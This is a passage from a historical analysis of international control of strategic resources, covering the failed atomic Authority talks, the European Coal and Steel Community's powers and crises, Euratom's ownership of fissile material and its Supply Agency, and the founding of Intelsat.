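John Hickerson, the American delegate, gave the Western reply in the 1949 debate where Clementis spoke. He argued that if governments kept the dangerous plants and materials, no inspection system could be stronger than "the good faith and intentions of the nations which possessed them". Like the consultants, he feared what a government could do with its own plants if it changed its mind. Vyshinsky had just told the Assembly's political committee that the Soviet Union was using atomic explosives to blow up mountains. Hickerson pointed out that the same explosives could destroy a city at any time.

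He also thought the Soviet inspection proposals were too weak to find secret plants. Periodic visits would cover only sites a government had declared, and a special investigation would require grounds for suspicion, which inspectors are least likely to have about a well-hidden site. Gromyko had replied to this complaint in 1948 by asking whether anyone pictured investigators "gallivanting about the territory of a foreign State" for no reason.

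Western delegates mostly conceded that the Authority would take away some national sovereignty, but denied that this mattered. Baruch said that every treaty takes away a little sovereignty and that nations sign treaties freely because they gain by them. Hector McNeil, the British delegate, told the Assembly that if governments shied away from giving up sovereign rights, "we might as well shut up shop".

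Hickerson's argument doesn't entirely favour ownership, though, because with only token guards the Authority would also have depended on its hosts' good faith. Ownership would still have given earlier warning, since everyone would notice a seizure but might miss a quiet diversion, but Hickerson spoke as if ownership would give certainty.

The system that governments eventually adopted resembles the Soviet proposals of 1947 more than Baruch's plan. IAEA inspectors visit nationally owned plants and can request special inspections elsewhere, but they cannot take over the plants.

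### Two votes and no treaty

The commission sent its first report to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. The Soviet Union had only abstained in the commission, but it could veto the plan in the Council. The Council returned the problem to the commission in March 1947, and a second report also failed to resolve it. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission acknowledged that negotiations had reached a stalemate. The United States, Britain and France then proposed suspending the commission's work and taking the question to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

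The Assembly approved the majority's plan on 4 November 1948 by 40 votes to 6. The vote changed little because the Assembly could only recommend a treaty. It also asked six governments, including the American and Soviet ones, to look for a basis for agreement. They were still talking when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In October they reported that the differences were fundamental. The Soviet Union, unlike the majority, put sovereignty above world security. The talks stopped in November.

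By then the American plan offered the Soviet Union less than it had in 1946. The Soviet Union no longer needed a treaty to end the American monopoly, and the American stockpile had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Hickerson assured the Assembly that nuclear fuel would be removed from American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same time, but Clementis complained that the plan's sponsors had avoided any commitment on when the ban would take effect.

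### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Any workable scheme had to proceed in stages, and each stage would favour one side. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack by revealing where its facilities were. Many American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the Truman administration had given up on agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

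Stalin alone may have been enough to prevent an agreement. In August 1945, before Baruch's appointment, he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko wrote four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either.

Wu puts more of the blame on American diplomacy. She thinks the negotiators relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that American policymaking was muddled but doubt that better policymaking would have produced a treaty. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in autumn 1945 and been succeeded by more accommodating leaders, or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both conventional and nuclear forces. They also warn that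 this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the result, so they put more weight on how the participants reasoned than on the outcome.

If Stalin would have refused any scheme that denied him the bomb, fairer voting rules would not have saved the Authority, and fear of an American majority cannot fully explain why the plan failed. But the fear was probably more than a pretext. Skobeltsyn had reason to be candid about what a control agency would be, and the Soviet Union consistently insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council, where it had a veto. A government that expects to lose every vote has a strong reason to stay out, and no Authority was possible without the Soviet Union, so fear of abuse can prevent a body from being created.

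The Authority was never set up, so the negotiations can't show whether an American majority on its board would have abused its power. The majority might have withheld reactor fuel from Soviet industry, as Vyshinsky predicted. It might also have acted as the trustee that the second report described, or its members might have fallen out over contracts and begun voting against each other.

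## Allocation without ownership: the European Coal and Steel Community

Six months after the atomic talks stopped, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed an international authority over two older war resources, coal and steel. His plan of 9 May 1950 would place French and German production under a common High Authority, and it invited other European countries to join. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg did, and the six governments signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) in Paris on 18 April 1951. The treaty did not require any of its signatories to give up a mine or a steelworks, whereas the American plan for uranium had met difficulties over ownership.

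### Why coal and steel

Armies needed steel for guns, tanks and railways, and steelmakers needed coal to smelt iron. Germany had the coal of the Ruhr and France had the iron ore of Lorraine, and they had fought three wars since 1870. In *The Declaration of 9 May 1950* (Robert Schuman Foundation, 1950), Schuman described regions that had long made "munitions of war, of which they have been the most constant victims". He said that pooling their output would make another war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

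Lilienthal's consultants wanted a rule that treated any national uranium mine as a warning. That could not work for steel, because every industrial country needs steelworks. Pooling could still make it harder to prepare for war. A government that wanted to rearm would have to expand its mills and take steel from civilian customers, and an authority with access to every firm's figures would probably notice.

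The High Authority did not need to own anything to do this. Common ownership would also have reopened domestic quarrels, since France had nationalised its coal mines in 1946 while private companies still owned most of its steelworks. Schuman said from the start that the plan would not decide who owned the firms, and Article 83 of the treaty confirms this. Ruhr mining companies kept ownership and possession of their coal.

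### What the High Authority could do

The High Authority had nine members, at most two from any one country. The governments chose eight of them by agreement, and those eight chose the ninth. Members could not take instructions from any government, and could not hold an interest in a coal or steel business during their term or for three years afterwards. The Authority decided by majority vote. Its decisions bound companies directly, and governments had to enforce its fines through their national legal systems.

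Schuman's declaration had mentioned no other institution, as a former insider points out in a memoir that CVCE, a University of Luxembourg archive on European integration, has published. During the negotiations the smaller countries insisted on a Council of Ministers, with one minister from each government, to keep the High Authority in check. How much the Council could do depended on the power in question:

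| Power | What the High Authority could do | What the Council had to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | Tax coal and steel production | Nothing up to 1 percent of average value; a two-thirds majority above that |
| Loans | Lend to coal and steel firms, or guarantee their loans | Nothing for the firms' own investments; unanimity for other works that would help the industry |
| Opinions on investment | Demand investment plans and publish a verdict on them | Nothing |
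| Prices | Ban discriminatory pricing; set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis | Nothing, though the High Authority had to consult it |
| Cartels and mergers | Ban or authorise them, and break up illegal mergers | Nothing in individual cases; a majority for the rule exempting small mergers |
| Production quotas (Article 58) | Limit each firm's output in a "manifest crisis" of falling demand | The quota system, by a special majority |
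| Allocation (Article 59) | Divide scarce coal and steel | Priorities, by unanimity; if it could not agree, the High Authority decided |

The levy gave the High Authority an income that it did not have to request from governments each year. Its officials could inspect a company's records with the same rights as the country's own tax inspectors. Most of its opinions on investment were advisory, but if a project depended on subsidies or protection that the treaty banned, an unfavourable opinion barred the firm from funding the project with any money except its own. The High Authority could fine a firm that ignored the bar up to the full amount it had wrongly spent.

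The special majority for quotas required the votes of four of the six governments, including at least one whose country produced 20 percent or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and Germany produced that much. If the vote split three to three, the High Authority could insist on its proposal, which would pass if both France and Germany were in favour. France and Germany could therefore block quotas together, but neither could do so alone.

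In a shortage, the Council was supposed to agree unanimously on which uses came first. If it failed, the High Authority would divide the supply among the countries according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal came from. Suppose country A mines 60 million tonnes, country B mines 30, and each normally burns 50. Together they are 10 million tonnes short. If A served itself first, it would have its usual 50 and B would have 40. If the High Authority shared the coal in proportion to normal consumption, each would get 45, and A would have to ship 15 million tonnes to B instead of 10.

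A deadlocked Council therefore prevented quotas in a glut, but in a shortage the decision passed to the High Authority. The treaty's drafters, writing when Europe was short of coal, provided this way around a deadlock only for shortages, but by the time the High Authority wanted to intervene, Europe had too much coal.

### The Court and the scrap levy

The treaty also created a court of seven judges. Governments, the Council and companies had one month to ask it to annul a High Authority decision, on the grounds that the High Authority had exceeded its competence, broken an important procedural rule, violated the treaty or misused its powers. Companies could challenge decisions addressed to them, but could challenge general rules only for a misuse of powers that affected them. The Court could not review the High Authority's assessment of the economic situation unless the High Authority had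 misused its powers or clearly misinterpreted the treaty. An appeal did not suspend a decision unless the Court ordered a suspension.

The best-known test of this system concerned scrap metal. Patrin (2021) reconstructed the case from the Court's archives in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*. Scrap was short in the 1950s, and imported scrap cost more than scrap from within the Community. The High Authority set up a scheme to spread the extra cost across all steel companies. If one steelmaker paid 40 for local scrap and another paid 60 for the same amount of imported scrap, full equalisation would leave both paying 50. Two private agencies in Brussels ran the scheme and calculated what each company owed.

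Meroni, a pair of medium-sized Italian steel firms, did not pay. The High Authority issued two enforceable demands, and Meroni challenged both before the Court in 1956. It complained that nobody had explained how the Brussels agencies calculated the sums, that big Italian steelmakers dominated the agencies, and that the scheme would ruin small firms. Gromyko had predicted that private monopolies would run an international atomic agency as they saw fit. If Meroni was right, the Brussels agencies were a small example of this.

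The High Authority first replied that it had adopted the agencies' figures and could add nothing to them. This was a poor defence, because companies could not sue the agencies and so had no way to challenge the figures. In a later submission, the High Authority argued instead that the agencies only applied criteria it had already laid down. Patrin found that the Court barely considered this argument.

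On 13 June 1958 the Court annulled both demands for payment, although all six governments had approved the scrap scheme through the Council's unanimous assent. It held that the High Authority could not give the agencies powers different from its own, and that it could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" under strict review, which ruled out discretion. In the second of the two judgments, *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the European Court of Justice considered the delegation as part of Meroni's complaint about misuse of powers.

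The Court annulled the two demands because the arrangement would have let the agencies favour large firms without anyone being able to check. It did not need proof that they had done so. The judgment annulled nothing else, but the rule has lasted. In 2014 the Court applied it to the EU financial markets regulator's powers over short-selling and found them limited enough to be lawful.

Judicial review worked here partly because the dispute was over money. The Court took well over a year to decide, but a company can recover a wrongful levy with little lasting harm. A country whose reactor had shut down for lack of fuel would gain much less from winning its case that late.

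### The coal crisis of 1959

By the late 1950s, cheap American coal, oil and gas were taking customers from European mines. In 1959 TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported more than 14 million tons of surplus coal in the Ruhr and 7 million in Belgium, whose mines were the least efficient. German companies had laid off 20,000 miners. The High Authority asked the Council to recognise a manifest crisis, which would allow production quotas and import restrictions.

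The High Authority did not want to impose quotas at once. In a note of 2 May, which CVCE reproduces, it said it did not need to set limits for individual firms as long as total output stayed within its forecasts. Several governments objected even to quotas held in reserve. The German government doubted that the crisis articles were the right tool, and its economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, preferred tariffs on imported coal and taxes on rival fuels. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. The French hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, which they saw as "exporting unemployment into France".

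On 14 May, the ministers of France, Germany and Italy voted against the High Authority's plan, and those of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it (Laybourn, 1959, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, Le Monde). Under the voting rule, the High Authority needed only one more vote, but it had to be French or German. If Italy had changed sides, the plan would still have failed, with four votes in favour and two against.

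Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, said that most of the ministers did not think the crisis was widespread and expected it to ease soon. He also thought that a supranational body should not restrict the output of individual companies, although Article 58 allowed this.

The ministers were wrong about the outlook, because coal consumption kept falling until at least 1970, according to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*. They may still have been right to refuse quotas. Quotas can help an industry through a slump, but coal was losing its market permanently, and limiting efficient mines would have kept some unviable ones open longer.

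Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community. That evening the Council agreed on help for Belgium's mines, including more money for miners on short time and permission for the government to subsidise prices. The High Authority also made individual grants to France and the Netherlands. The High Authority had lost one power but could still act, although CVCE thinks the episode damaged its influence.

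### The steel crisis of 1980

Steel demand slumped after 1974 while new plants were still opening. The European Commission had taken over the High Authority's duties in 1967, when the three European Communities merged their executives. From 1977 it persuaded steelmakers to limit their deliveries, and it set minimum prices for some products. In 1980 prices fell sharply and the voluntary limits broke down. That October the Commission declared a manifest crisis with the Council's assent and imposed compulsory quotas on each firm for crude steel and the main rolled products. Quotas remained in some form until 1988.

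The later wording of Article 58, in EUR-Lex's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, still leaves the executive to decide whether there is a crisis and still requires the Council's assent. The Commission had no stronger legal power than the High Authority, so the explanation must be what the governments wanted.

In 1959 the coal glut hurt Belgium most, and several governments expected to lose more from quotas than from the glut. By 1980 steelmakers in all the large member countries were in trouble, and each government feared that its neighbours would subsidise their mills and flood the market. Quotas offered them something like a truce, and they had already tried voluntary restraint. A minister in 1959 could say that the market would soon recover, but this was hard to believe in 1980, after six years of slump.

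Coal ministers also had an easier option. As Jeanneney pointed out, each government could act alone to restrict coal imports from outside the Community. Much of the trouble in steel came from competition between members, which a government could not block without breaking up the common market.

The Council's approval of quotas depended on how widely the damage had spread. Belgium, which was mostly alone in its serious trouble, received money instead of quotas. As Jeanneney had predicted, the quotas of the 1980s also held back companies with modern plants. The German steelmaker Klöckner exceeded its quota and fought the resulting fines in court.

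The treaty expired on 23 July 2002, at the end of its fifty-year term. The governments chose not to renew it, and coal and steel came under the ordinary rules of the European Community. The change was undramatic, partly because the ECSC had never taken ownership of the mines and so had none to return.

### Did it make war impossible?

The European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950* presents the pool as the work of governments determined to prevent another terrible war. Taken literally, Schuman's promise was too strong, because nothing in the treaty limits how much steel a country may put into weapons. If a German government had ordered the Ruhr mills to make tanks in breach of the common market rules, the High Authority would have had to record the violation, set a deadline and wait for any appeal to the Court. With a two-thirds majority in the Council, it could then have withheld payments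 due to Germany or let the other members depart from the market rules in response, but the mills would have stayed in German hands throughout.

Many other things stood in the way of a Franco-German war in 1950. American, British and French troops were stationed in West Germany, which had no army until 1955. An International Authority for the Ruhr already decided how much of the region's coal and steel Germany had to export. The United States had promised to defend France through NATO, and it supported Schuman's plan from the beginning. Schuman told Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, about the plan before the French cabinet had approved it. In 1954 the United States lent the High Authority $100 million. The plan also needed the occupiers' acceptance. CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration* lists an address of 23 May 1950 in which Jean Monnet, the plan's main designer, explained the High Authority's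 powers to the council of the Allied High Commission, through which the three powers supervised West Germany.

Later history also suggests that the pool was not essential to peace. France and Germany have not gone to war since the treaty expired, and Britain stayed at peace with all six members for the two decades before it joined.

The Community probably helped the settlement last. The Ruhr Authority controlled only German industry, and Germans resented it. The High Authority had the same powers over a mine in Lorraine as over one in the Ruhr, so West Germany could join as an equal and had a reason to stay once the occupation ended. The United States also protected both France and West Germany and wanted them to cooperate. No outside power could do the same for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, so the Community is weak evidence that pooling a war resource can reconcile rivals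 who are still arming against each other.

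## Legal title without possession: Euratom and its Supply Agency

The six governments that had set up the High Authority, which regulated coal and steel without owning them, signed a treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957 to create the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. It came into being on 1 January 1958. Article 86 of the treaty makes special fissile materials, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, Euratom's property. Article 87 gives anyone who lawfully holds these materials an unlimited right to use and consume them. Under Article 52, a Supply Agency has the right of option (the right to buy first) on nuclear materials from the member countries, and the exclusive right to conclude contracts for supplying them.

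Euratom now has 27 members. It is legally separate from the European Union, though the same institutions run both. Its legal position is a little like that of the owner Lilienthal's consultants wanted in 1946, but power companies buy, keep and burn the fuel much as they would if they owned it.

### Why the Six chose ownership

In the mid-1950s the United States and Britain together controlled most of the uranium outside the Soviet bloc, as Skogmar (1999) describes in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*. Enrichment was even more concentrated. The American plants used about 12 percent of the electricity the country produced in 1956, and Washington kept the technology secret. At the end of 1954 France asked Britain for help with an enrichment plant, but the Americans objected and the British had to refuse. West Germany had no uranium deposits, and occupation rules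 barred it from significant nuclear work until 1955.

France pushed hardest for a monopoly. *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, Deschamps's account of the negotiations, reports that the French delegates presented it as the best way to guarantee equal access and to control what users did with the material. They expected that without such control the Americans would refuse to cooperate or would impose their own checks. Deschamps thinks France mainly wanted to prevent an independent German atomic industry and to get cheap fuel for its own plants. In December 1956 the French also asked for preferential supply for ten years, which was hard to reconcile with equal access.

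Germany resisted because it wanted to promote its own industry. France offered exceptions for cases where Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive or on worse terms than the world market's. In February 1957 the governments settled the ownership question by limiting Euratom's ownership to special fissile materials. Ore and natural uranium remained the property of whoever had bought or mined them.

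American practice made public ownership seem normal. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, quoted in Brush's *Permanence of Powers* (1973), gave the government all title to special nuclear material, although private firms could make supply agreements among themselves. Mathijsen, a legal adviser at Euratom, wrote in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom* (1961) that private ownership had seemed unacceptable when governments drafted the European treaty.

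Each of the six governments could have owned the material on its own territory, as the American government did. Vassanelli (1969) argued in *Euratom*, a review of how the Community worked, that this would have put countries with little or no material at a disadvantage. A single European owner also made it easier to reach agreements with the United States, which was more willing to share materials with an organised group than with separate countries. The United States gave up its own model in 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership of special nuclear material, but Euratom kept its title.

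### What the title amounts to

Mathijsen wondered what Euratom's ownership could mean "when all the attributes of property belong to others", but found that it did have a few consequences. A holder cannot sell the material on its own authority, and Euratom, as owner, could reclaim material sent out of the Community without permission. Courts and officials also cannot seize it unless the Court of Justice agrees, which should protect a bankrupt utility's fuel from its creditors.

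Euratom does not gain financially from its ownership. The Supply Agency is supposed to record the value of the material in a special account. If a utility imports enriched uranium worth €50 million, the Agency would credit the utility with €50 million because Euratom becomes the owner, and debit it the same amount because the utility keeps the fuel. The entries cancel out, so no money changes hands. The utility takes any later gain or loss in the fuel's value.

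At first, some lawyers thought that Euratom could not lease fuel from abroad, because the foreign lessor would still own it. Leasing was cheaper than buying at the time. Mathijsen answered that Euratom's title was essentially administrative, so a foreign lessor could own the same material at the same time. Vassanelli quotes the legal scholar Böhm, who thought that Euratom's ownership had none of the legal characteristics of traditional ownership.

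If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the European Commission, Euratom's executive, can issue anything from a warning to an order withdrawing the company's nuclear material. This is Euratom's strongest power over a holder, and it doesn't depend on ownership, since the order can cover natural uranium, which Euratom does not own.

Euratom's title also extends only to material under its safeguards, which exclude material that a government is preparing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. France could therefore make bombs from fissile material that Euratom neither owned nor inspected. The Atomic Development Authority was to own such material so that no government could make bombs from it. Skogmar concludes that in the long run Euratom mostly served to safeguard West Germany's status as a country without nuclear weapons.

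### Buying fuel for one reactor

Suppose a Finnish utility buys 200 tonnes of natural uranium from a Canadian mine. Under the Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), it can choose the seller and negotiate the price itself. It then has ten working days to send the Agency the signed contract, which must state the quantity, origin, price and delivery schedule. The Agency normally has another ten working days to decide whether to sign the contract as well, and the contract is void until it does.

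The Agency can refuse to sign a contract that might prejudice the treaty's objectives, but it has to give reasons. The utility can appeal to the Commission, which must rule within a month. The Commission can also veto the Agency's decisions. A contract that runs for more than ten years needs the Commission's approval.

Once the deal goes through, the utility owns the uranium. It sends the uranium to a French plant for enrichment and only has to notify the Agency of that contract, because the treaty treats enrichment as processing. The plant turns the 200 tonnes into roughly 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which Euratom then owns. As Vassanelli notes, title passes the moment someone produces or imports the material, whether or not Euratom knows it exists. The other 180 tonnes or so, now depleted in uranium-235, never become Euratom's property.

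The utility then loads the fuel and runs the reactor for several years, during which some of the uranium turns into plutonium. Euratom owns the plutonium too, but the utility keeps it. Article 62 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* lets the utility use the plutonium for its own needs, store it with the Agency's authorisation, or, under certain conditions, pass it to a connected company.

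| Stage | Title | Custody | Who allocates | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying natural uranium | Mine, then utility | Mine, then utility's contractors | Utility chooses; Agency signs | Agency, Commission, Canadian government |
| Enrichment in France | Utility, then Euratom | Enrichment plant | Utility chooses; Agency receives notice | The plant, by refusing the work |
| Use in the reactor | Euratom | Utility | Utility | Commission, for a safeguards violation |
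| Sale of surplus enriched uranium in the EU | Euratom | Seller, then buyer | Seller and buyer choose; Agency signs | Agency, Commission |

Euratom never has custody of the material. The treaty lets the Agency hold commercial stocks, and the Commission can order emergency stocks, but in practice utilities have kept their own reserves.

### From central buyer to co-signatory

The drafters had expected the Agency to do much more. Under Article 60, users report what they need and producers report what they can offer. The Agency then circulates the offers, collects the orders and announces the terms on which it can fill them. In a shortage it divides the supply in proportion to the orders, much as the High Authority could with coal if governments failed to agree on priorities.

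By the time the Agency opened on 1 June 1960, almost every nuclear product was in surplus, so the Commission had little reason to centralise purchases that companies could easily make themselves. It approved a simplified procedure, under which a buyer and seller negotiated a natural uranium contract and sent it to the Agency. If the Agency did not object within eight days, the contract counted as concluded. Mathijsen thought this kept to the spirit of the treaty, because the Agency would still learn about prices and supplies and could object.

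The Agency no longer treats silence as approval, and the 2021 rules require it to sign. It can also suspend the simplified procedure and buy centrally if it finds regular supply in danger. EU users would then have priority over customers elsewhere. The Agency does not appear to have used this power, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Under Article 66, users may buy directly from outside the Community for a year at a time if the Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessively high prices. This gives users a lawful way to keep their reactors running when the Agency fails to supply them. The provision resembles one of the exceptions that France had offered in 1956.

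### France ignores the monopoly

France had called the monopoly non-negotiable in 1956 but later refused to obey it. The treaty required the Council of Ministers, after seven years, either to confirm the supply chapter or to adopt new provisions. The Commission proposed amendments in November 1964, but the Council neither confirmed nor replaced the chapter. *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (Roemer, 1971), which advised the judges in the case that followed, recounts that in November 1965 the French government told French companies that the chapter no longer applied.

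The French Atomic Energy Commission, a state body, then traded without telling the Agency. It imported 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from a German centre, 116 kilograms of plutonium from Italy and more plutonium from Canada. It also supplied about two tonnes of enriched uranium to an Italian agency. The European Commission found out in 1968 from its inspectors' reports. Lilienthal's consultants had hoped that ownership would make inspectors' work easier, but in this case the inspectors found that a government had bypassed the owner.

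The Commission took France to court in 1971. According to the European Court of Justice's *Case 7/71* (1971), France argued that the chapter had expired and that nobody had really applied it. The drafters had expected a shortage of uranium, but a surplus had appeared instead. France said the Agency had never organised a common purchase of natural uranium and had never used even its reduced power to reject a contract.

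The French said that the Agency's role in enriched uranium was a formality as well, because almost all enriched uranium came from the US Atomic Energy Commission. That body required the name of the user and the intended use for each purchase, so Washington effectively decided who received the fuel. France did not want to depend on a foreign monopoly and was building its own enrichment plant, while its neighbours preferred cheap American supplies.

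The Commission, by contrast, thought the American monopoly was a good reason for Europeans to buy together. It also thought that French firms trading outside the system would have an unfair advantage over firms that obeyed the rules.

The judges agreed with France that the Agency had not produced a market price for fissile materials. But they held that it had still guaranteed users in different countries equal access under an agreement with the United States, and that governments could not drop a binding rule just because the market had made it less necessary. Member states had transferred real powers to a permanent Community and could take them back only where the treaty expressly allowed it. France lost on all the trading complaints and had to pay the costs, but it was not fined.

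France had described the market fairly accurately, but the Court would not let one government decide that a common monopoly was out of date. The judges also said that the supply chapter remained in force temporarily, until the Council confirmed or replaced it. New provisions need a unanimous vote, and the Council has never agreed on any, so the temporary arrangement, and the monopoly with it, has lasted for more than sixty years.

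### A buyer and a seller the Agency turned down

In November 1993 the German company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, which ran a nuclear power station in Lower Saxony, submitted to the Agency a contract to buy natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. A month later the Agency had not signed, and the company complained to the Commission. On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract, but only on condition that none of the uranium came from the Commonwealth of Independent States, which included Russia and most of the other former Soviet republics. Large amounts of cheap uranium were coming from there, and the Agency wanted to limit Europe's dependence on that supply.

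The company objected that it had followed the rules and that the Agency had never told it what the supply quotas were. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) held that submitting a complete contract gives nobody a right to have it signed. The treaty requires the Agency to fill orders unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it, so the courts also had to consider whether a policy of diversifying suppliers could count as one. They rejected the company's case in 1997 and its appeal in 1999.

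The complaint about secrecy had some merit. A utility that doesn't know the limit cannot plan its purchases around it or tell whether the Agency is applying the same limit to its competitors. Meroni had won in 1958 on a similar complaint about unexplained figures, but private agencies had produced those figures. The Supply Agency's discretion came from the treaty and its rules, and the Commission supervised it.

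EU governments endorsed the policy later that year. When the EU and Russia signed a partnership agreement on Corfu in June 1994, the Council and the Commission also agreed on an unpublished joint declaration. By most accounts, it aimed to limit Russian supplies to about a fifth of Europe's needs. The Agency could apply the limit by refusing or amending individual contracts, so the EU did not have to pass an import quota.

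The Agency's other contested refusal concerned a producer, the Portuguese mining company Empresa Nacional de Urânio, which had lost a long-term contract covering almost three-quarters of its output. The company asked the Agency to find a buyer or to use its right of option and buy the uranium itself. The Agency looked for users to take the uranium, found none, and never gave the company a proper answer.

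The company turned to the Commission, which also failed to decide within the month the treaty allows. In February 1993 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Agency's silence amounted to a refusal and that the Commission had broken the treaty by not responding in time, but the ruling did not lead to any uranium sales. The *Commission Decision of 19 July 1993* (1993) rejected the company's requests, and the courts upheld the rejection in 1995 and again on appeal in 1997, more than seven years after the dispute began.

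The right of option therefore lets the Agency buy a producer's uranium but does not oblige it to. Its duty to fill orders protects users, most of whom wanted cheap uranium from anywhere in the early 1990s. The German company wanted the same freedom, but the Agency limited it to protect Europe's long-term security. Neither case shows officials enriching themselves or one member state capturing the Agency, but both companies waited years for a final answer.

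### Britain leaves with its plutonium

Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and left both Euratom and the EU on 31 January 2020, although their rules still applied to it until the end of that year. Britain had about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, the largest such stock in the world, nearly all of it at Sellafield in north-west England. Euratom had legal title to most of the stock.

Under the Withdrawal Agreement between Britain and the EU, special fissile material in Britain ceased to be Euratom's property at the end of 2020 and became the property of whoever had held the right to use it. The plutonium did not move, and nobody paid Euratom for it, but Britain had to reimburse the EU for the safeguards equipment that Euratom left behind.

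The agreement was more protective of material in Britain that belonged, in the everyday sense, to companies or governments in the remaining member states. Euratom gave up its title to this material as well, but kept the right to conclude contracts to supply it to others. It can also require the holders to deposit the material with the Agency or in a store that the Commission can supervise. The negotiators could therefore preserve the useful parts of ownership by writing them into the agreement as separate rights.

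Leaving Euratom burdened Britain more in other ways. Britain had to build its own inspection system and sign new nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia, because Euratom's agreements no longer covered it.

Britain's departure was an easy test of Euratom's claims, because Britain already had its own nuclear weapons and no government tried to stop it from keeping the plutonium. If a departing country had refused to recognise those claims, Euratom could have gone to court or asked the other members to cut off supplies, but it had no one at the site to stop the material from being moved.

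### Russian fuel

EU utilities still buy Russian nuclear fuel, although the EU has been trying to reduce its dependence on Russian energy since 2022. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards ending Russian energy imports* (2025) reports that more than 2,800 tonnes of uranium, in enriched or fuel form, came from Russia in 2024. Seven member states imported Russian enriched uranium or uranium services that year.

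Russian enrichment deliveries to EU utilities rose in 2025 from 2.45 million to 2.735 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, according to Agency figures reported in S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026). Russia's share of the total fell from 23.6 to 22.6 percent because enrichment from within the EU grew much faster, reaching 72.9 percent of the total. Russia's share is close to the level that the 1994 Corfu declaration reportedly aimed for.

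In 2025 the Commission planned to use the Agency's signature again. The roadmap text in World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia* includes plans to restrict new Russian contracts that the Agency must co-sign and to make Russian enriched uranium less competitive through trade measures. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, then said that gas would come first, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In June 2026, Agence Europe's *Dan Jørgensen announces ‘REPowerEU’ regulation for nuclear sector by end of year* reported that he had promised a regulation on the nuclear sector before 2027.

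The 1994 case suggests that the Agency could already refuse a contract because the uranium was Russian. The delay probably has more to do with the consequences of a ban. Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems could buy uranium elsewhere, at worst at a higher price, but several central and eastern European countries run reactors of Soviet design that Russia has traditionally fuelled. A refusal could leave them short of fuel until other manufacturers can supply it. *Security of supply for nuclear materials and services*, which Hübel (2025) presented on the Agency's behalf, recommended that companies build up stocks, diversify their suppliers and check where their uranium was mined.

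Refusing to sign contracts would also stop only part of the trade. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that enrichment counts as processing (*Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty*, reprinted in Times Higher Education). A utility that buys enriched uranium from Russia needs the Agency's signature, but one that sends its own natural uranium there for enrichment and takes it back only has to notify the Agency. Under the supply chapter, the Commission can block this second kind of deal only if it considers that the work cannot be done efficiently, safely and without loss of material, so blocking it for political reasons would require separate legislation.

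## Ownership by member investors: Intelsat and Inmarsat

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, was a more ordinary owner than Euratom, which has legal title to fuel that utilities pay for and keep. Intelsat's members put up the money, owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid, and charged for their use. The satellites relayed telephone calls and television between ground antennas, called earth stations, which belonged to the countries that used them. An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), ran the system for the members. Membership grew from 11 countries in 1964 to more than 100 by 1978, according to COMSAT (1978).

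### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s only the United States had launched communications satellites, and it could have built a global system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it did not. The American telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own system, mainly to serve the busy routes between rich countries. The Kennedy administration wanted one that also reached poor countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some government control. Telephone carriers could buy half the shares and the public the other half, and the President appointed three of the fifteen directors.

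The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for talks in Rome in February 1964, observed that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the country had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They insisted on negotiating as a bloc, although COMSAT preferred to deal with them one at a time. They accepted American control for a few years in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later.

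The Pentagon endangered the arrangement in 1964 when it discussed reserving about half the system's capacity for American military traffic. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in such a system, and President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, James O'Connell, warned that the idea would make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical. The Pentagon built its own satellites instead.

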